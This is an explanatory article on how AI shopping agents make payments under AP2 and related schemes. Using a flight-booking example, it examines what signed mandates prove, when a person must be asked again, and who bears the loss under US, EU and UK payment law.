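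In one of the two arrangements that AP2 describes, the agent's provider holds the signing key instead of the user. The provider collects the user's consent on its own screen and signs with that key, which the agent must not be able to access. This is simpler for users, but if a user later denies having agreed to the purchase, the main evidence against them comes from the provider.

Much of the decision is outside the AP2 specification. It doesn't cover how the agent works out what the user wants, how it should search, how one agent might pass a mandate to another, how long to keep the records, or how to resolve a dispute. On liability, AP2 is meant only to supply evidence that payment networks can use to decide who is responsible.

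### Booking the best flight home

In an example from AP2's documentation, a user wants one model of gold sneaker in one size. The open mandates specify the shoe and a single shop, limit the price to $200 and expire after an hour. The agent buys the shoe for $199. The agent has almost nothing to judge, because only one product can satisfy the mandates.

Most requests are looser. Suppose a traveller tells her agent to book "a non-stop flight under $600 that gets me home before Friday, the best one", and then goes into a meeting. The agent has to turn this sentence into limits that other companies' software can check.

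| Condition | What the standard limits can check | What they leave to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Under $600 | The payment is in dollars and no more than $599.99 | Whether she will also need to pay for a bag |
| Non-stop | The flight's identifier is on a list she approved | Whether the listed flights really are non-stop |
| Home before Friday | The same | Which airport counts as home, and how long she needs to get from there to her door |
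| The best one | Nothing | The choice |

The price is the easiest condition to check, but the documentation is inconsistent about units. It defines the limit in cents, so $599.99 should appear as 59999, yet one of its examples gives a limit of 100.50. If the agent wrote 60000 and the wallet read it as dollars, the traveller would have approved a $60,000 fare. The group that takes over the specification should fix the inconsistency before anyone relies on it.

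AP2 has no standard limit for the number of stops or the arrival time. Its standard "execution date" limit restricts the day of payment, so a mandate that set this limit to "before Friday" would allow a flight home next month as long as the agent paid by Thursday.

The agent could search first and have the traveller approve a list of acceptable flights. The airline's software would then check that the identifier of the flight in the basket is on the list, but it would not check the agent's descriptions of the flights. If the agent had misread a timetable and labelled a flight with a change in Denver "non-stop", the traveller could approve it because of the label, the identifier would match, and she would be booked on a one-stop flight. The list would also exclude any flight that goes on sale after she has signed.

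Alternatively, the industry could define new limits, such as "no stops" and "scheduled arrival before midnight on Thursday". AP2 allows this if someone specifies each limit's data format and exactly how to evaluate the limit. But anyone checking a mandate must treat limits they don't recognise as failed, so until the airline supports the new limits, every such mandate will be rejected or go back to the traveller. This default is sensible because ignoring unknown limits would let more purchases through, including many the user had tried to rule out.

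Even a well-defined limit to non-stop flights would rely on the airline's own timetable and, at first, on the airline's own check. The airline gains from the sale, but a false answer would be easy to expose later because the airline signs the checkout, and its signature would cover the flight details.

### What a valid mandate does not prove

Suppose the agent finds four flights, all due to land on Thursday (these are invented too).

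| Flight | Fare | Stops | Lands | Within the price limit? | On a correct list of non-stop flights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $345 | 1 | 6 p.m. | Yes | No |
| B | $410 | None | 2 p.m. | Yes | Yes |
| C | $589 | None | 11:40 p.m. | Yes | Yes |
| D | $610 | None | 12 noon | No | Yes |

The airline and the wallet would accept either B or C. On these facts B looks clearly better, because it costs $179 less and C lands so late that the traveller would reach her house on Friday. But if her meeting runs until 1 p.m. on Thursday, she will miss B, and C is the only one of the four flights that comes close to what she asked for. The agent can check her calendar to find out. The signed mandates for C would be the same whether the agent checked the calendar and every airline on the route or bought the first flight it saw.

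A valid mandate therefore shows that the agent had permission and stayed within the limits that software could check, but not that it had support for its choice. If the traveller's evidence requirements include "she can reach the airport in time", then even if every signature is valid, buying B without opening the calendar is a premature action.

Replacing "best" with an objective criterion does not necessarily make the agent's choice easier to check. Confirming that it bought "the cheapest non-stop flight" requires the fares of the flights it did not buy, and the signed checkout contains only the fare of the one it did. To protect the traveller's privacy, AP2 also has the agent show each company only the parts of her mandate that the company needs, so the airline wouldn't normally see which rival flights she would have accepted. For the traveller to check the choice, the agent would have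 to save its search results with the times and fares, which AP2 doesn't require.

The limits are still valuable because, according to AP2, they cap the harm an agent can do even if it chooses badly or follows a malicious instruction. The traveller could lose at most $599.99 on a useless ticket.

This cap holds only if the agent can't use the same mandate twice. The specification forbids the agent to sign a second purchase until it has a receipt showing that the first one failed, and calls for ordinary code that the language model can't access to protect those receipts. Credential providers and networks may reject overlapping purchases, but they aren't required to. If the agent's software failed and no one else checked for overlapping purchases, one mandate could pay for two tickets, for a total of $1,199.98. An issuer that accepts agents' payments would be wise to keep its own count of purchases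 under each mandate.

Expiry dates also limit the harm. AP2 recommends the shortest period that lets the agent finish the job. An hour is enough to buy sneakers that are in stock. An agent waiting for a fare to drop might need a week, and the traveller's plans may change in that time, so the agent should recheck her calendar before paying (see the last section).

### When a person must be asked again

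AP2's *Flow Examples* shows how a purchase can be sent back to an absent user for approval. A merchant or credential provider that can't confirm a limit returns an error called "unresolved constraint", and the user is then asked to approve the finished purchase. A merchant can also require confirmation when it isn't sure it can supply what the user wanted, for example because the request didn't name a specific product, as would be the case for most flight requests.

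Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, developed with Google, leaves more to the merchant's judgment. According to The Paypers' *Mastercard and Google launch Verifiable Intent*, the framework links the user's identity, the instruction and the resulting action in one tamper-resistant record. When the user is present, the record confirms that they approved the basket. When the user is absent, it gives the merchant enough information to decide whether to ask for more confirmation. Mastercard has contributed the framework to FIDO as well.

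Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets a merchant distinguish a genuine shopping agent from other automated visitors. A merchant needs to do this before it accepts an order, but recognising the agent doesn't settle whether a person should confirm the flight. Visa's pilot with BILL and Billtrust, described at the start, shows that the company is willing to let some business payments run without human authentication.

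Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) give a more definite answer in *Provable Authority*, a proposal from the executives of ChainIT, which sells identity and payment software. Under the proposal, which is mainly for organisations, a manager with authority to pay grants the agent a narrower version of that authority. The agent can pay within that grant without asking, but it needs a person's approval for a new payee, a changed destination, a higher amount, an irreversible payment method, or a material change in the evidence.

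In the proposal's example, a finance director may approve payments of up to $100,000 but needs a second approver above $25,000. She lets a purchasing agent pay approved cloud-computing vendors up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month.

- The agent pays a $3,800 invoice from an established vendor by itself.
- Later in the month, when $5,000 of the allowance is left, it proposes two $4,000 payments at the same moment. The system sets aside money for one and refuses the other, so the two can't both spend the same allowance.
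- The agent then proposes paying $50,000 to a new vendor. The director and a second person must each approve that exact payment, and their approval doesn't raise the agent's limit for the next one.

| Scheme | What sends the decision back to a person | Who applies the test |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 | A limit that can't be confirmed, or a merchant's doubt about what the user wanted | The merchant or credential provider |
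| Verifiable Intent | The merchant's view that more confirmation is needed | The merchant |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Nothing specific, since its purpose is to identify the agent | – |
| Provable Authority | A new payee, changed destination, higher amount, irreversible payment or changed evidence | Software, using rules that the organisation chose in advance |

Provable Authority comes closest to what the company with the supplier's invoice needs, because it would always refer a changed bank account to a person. But Blackburn and colleagues report no tests of it, and they say it can't remove some risks, including that a properly authorised person may be deceived about whether an invoice is legitimate.

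None of the four schemes is designed to detect that flight B leaves during the traveller's meeting, even if it is on her list and costs $410. Only the agent or its provider could detect that, or establish that the agent had never opened her calendar. A provider could add its own rule, for example requiring the agent to check with her when two acceptable flights differ by more than $100 or when it hasn't been able to see her plans.

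Card companies may soon exchange more of this information. EMVCo, the technical body that manages the specifications for chip cards, has released a draft framework for agents' card payments and asked for comments. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that the framework would let merchants, issuers and networks access what the consumer authorised an agent to do, which they don't routinely exchange today. An issuer could then see that the traveller had set a limit of $600, but not whether she would have wanted flight C.

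### Who bears the loss

AP2 raises the question of who is accountable for an incorrect purchase but doesn't answer it: the user, the agent's developer, the merchant, the card issuer or another company in the chain. Existing law and the card networks' rules therefore apply. These were written for people with cards and passwords, and courts have had little opportunity to apply them to AI agents, so what follows is partly a prediction.

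**Debit cards in the United States.** Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumers' accounts and limits a consumer's losses from unauthorised ones. The limit is $50 if she reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of discovering the loss. A transfer is unauthorised if someone else started it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit. But if she gave another person her card or login, she is responsible for what they do with it, even if they go beyond her instructions, until she tells the bank they no longer have permission.

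It is unclear how this applies to software. The regulation defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, and the agent is neither. A court could treat the agent as the traveller's tool, in which case she made the payment herself. Or it could treat the provider as the person she gave access to, in which case the exception probably applies. Under both readings, she would usually bear the cost of a poor choice. She would have a much better claim if a criminal had stolen the agent's payment credentials, because she did not give the criminal access.

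**Credit cards in the United States.** Regulation Z caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50. Use is unauthorised when the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority can exist when the cardholder's own conduct makes someone look authorised.

*Martin v. American Express* (1978) shows how this can work with a human agent. A man gave his card to a business associate and, by his account, told him to charge no more than $500. The associate charged about $5,300. The Alabama Court of Civil Appeals held that the $50 cap did not apply, because the cardholder had voluntarily let the associate use the card. The cardholder said he had also written to American Express asking it not to let his account exceed $1,000, but this did not change the result.

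An AP2 mandate may put the traveller in a stronger position. If the agent paid $640 on a $600 mandate, the wallet or the network would have had her signed limit and should have refused the payment. Her lawyer could argue that this differs from a spoken instruction that the card company never received. No US court has to accept that argument, but it would be hard to make without the mandate.

Regulation Z also lets cardholders dispute billing errors, including charges for goods or services that the merchant did not deliver as agreed. A cardholder may have a claim if the airline sold her a non-stop flight that stopped in Denver, but probably not if it delivered the flight her agent ordered. Card networks' dispute rules are similar. They have categories for fraud, services not provided and goods not as described, but none for disliking what an agent chose.

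**Business transfers in the United States.** Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have enacted, governs wires sent by companies, which consumer protections don't cover. If a company and its bank have agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure, and the bank follows it in good faith, the company is generally bound by the payment order even if nobody at the company authorised it. The company can avoid this liability by proving that the order came from neither someone it had trusted with payments nor someone who got in through a source it controlled. An order from the company's own AI agent would rarely meet that exception.

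Article 4A also lets the receiving bank rely on the account number when the name and number on a payment refer to different people, unless the bank knows of the conflict. In the supplier example, the company's agent had permission and the payment went to the account on the order, so the company would probably bear the $40,000 loss unless somebody managed to recall the money.

**The EU and the UK.** European law relies more on how the customer approved the payment. *Strong customer authentication* requires at least two independent proofs, such as a phone and a fingerprint. For online payments, it must also tie the approval to a specific amount and payee, which is called dynamic linking. The UK kept similar rules after it left the EU. If a payment is unauthorised and the customer's bank didn't require strong authentication, the customer generally bears no loss unless she acted fraudulently.

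Approving a finished checkout in AP2 fits these rules well, since the user sees both the airline and the price. An open mandate fits badly because a traveller who signs "up to $599.99, from any of these three airlines" has fixed neither the amount nor the payee. European practice allows merchants to collect some later payments, such as variable phone bills, under an agreement that the customer authenticated at the start. It is unsettled whether a purchase that an agent starts counts as one of these.

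EU law gives customers a further right when a merchant starts a payment and the customer had not agreed to an exact amount. The customer can ask for a refund within eight weeks if the amount was more than she could reasonably have expected. A traveller who set a limit of $600 could hardly make that claim about a charge of $589. UK banks must also reimburse many consumers and very small businesses that criminals trick into sending a bank transfer, but that scheme doesn't cover an agent's poor choice of flight.

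The table applies these rules to the traveller. It shows who would most likely bear the loss at first if she used a credit card in the United States, though her agreement with the provider may later shift that loss.

| What went wrong | Who probably bears the loss at first |
|---|---|
| A thief used stolen payment details to buy a ticket | The card issuer or the merchant, apart from at most $50 |
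| The airline sold a one-stop flight as non-stop | The airline |
| The agent paid $640 on a $600 mandate | Disputed, with the mandate as evidence for the traveller |
| The agent bought flight B, which she couldn't catch | The traveller |

Cancelling might help her in the last case. US rules require airlines to offer either a free 24-hour hold or free cancellation within 24 hours of booking, but only for reservations made at least a week before departure. A traveller trying to get home by Friday has probably booked too late to qualify.

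### The user against the agent's provider

If the bank owes the traveller nothing, she can still seek compensation from the company that supplied the agent. She might argue that the company was negligent, because a competent agent would have checked her calendar before spending $410, or that it broke a promise in its advertising. The company would answer that she approved the limits, that the agent kept to them, and that its terms of service make her responsible for purchases. Consumer law may override some of those terms, depending on where she lives.

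Under US federal law, a contract isn't invalid merely because an electronic agent took part in making it, provided that the agent's action is legally attributable to the person bound by the contract. The airline can therefore usually hold her to the ticket. That law doesn't address whether the provider then owes her the $410.

In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a customer about C$800 after its chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Air Canada ran the chatbot for its own business and the customer relied on what it said, whereas a shopping agent acts for the user who chose and instructed it, so a court might divide the responsibility differently. The AI AGENT Act (S. 5051), a US Senate bill, will not change the traveller's position unless Congress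 enacts it.

The provider usually has the best evidence. It can see whether the agent opened the calendar, how many flights it compared and whether it noticed the 1 p.m. meeting. The traveller has only her mandates and receipts, which show nothing wrong. If the provider signed the mandates on her behalf, it also created the proof of her consent. A fair arrangement would routinely give users a copy of the agent's searches and results, and would require a provider that had kept no records to explain why its agent's choice was reasonable.

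There is also a case for limiting the provider's liability. Users give vague instructions and sometimes change their minds. If the provider had to refund every flight that somebody later regretted, a traveller could book through an agent, watch for a cheaper fare and then claim that the first choice had been wrong. The provider could avoid this if it had to pay only when the agent skipped a check it should have made. That would mean judging the agent on the information it had when it bought the ticket, regardless of how the trip turned out.

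### How liability changes who asks for evidence

In card payments, liability already affects how much evidence companies ask for. Merchants have long used 3-D Secure, an extra check in which the card issuer verifies the customer, partly because a successful check usually moves the cost of fraud from the merchant to the issuer.

The same effect appears with the traveller's $589 ticket. Suppose asking her to confirm would lose one sale in ten, because she doesn't answer in time, but would catch every bad purchase. Each company below would lose the whole $589 if it were liable. The earnings are invented.

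| Liable party | Earns on the sale | Average cost of asking | Asks if the chance of a bad purchase is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | $40 | $4.00 | 0.68% |
| Card issuer | $10 | $1.00 | 0.17% |
| Agent provider | $5 | $0.50 | 0.08% |

If the chance of a bad purchase were 0.5%, a liable issuer or provider would ask the user to confirm, but a liable airline would not, because it has more to lose from an abandoned sale. A company that isn't liable would never ask, since asking could only cost it money. The lowest cut-off for asking isn't necessarily best for the user, because a liable provider that asked about every $12 purchase would soon teach her to approve without reading, as happened with many of the human reviewers described earlier.

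Liability also affects which evidence companies want. Under most of these laws, a bank's loss depends on whether the customer authorised the payment, so banks and merchants have good reason to pay for the signatures, fingerprints and records of limits that AP2 and Verifiable Intent supply. Neither a bank nor an airline loses anything when an authorised agent picks a flight that the traveller can't catch because she is in a meeting, so neither has much reason to ask whether the agent checked her calendar. The traveller bears that cost unless her contract or a court moves it to the provider. A provider that had to refund flight B would have a financial reason to make its agent check the calendar first.
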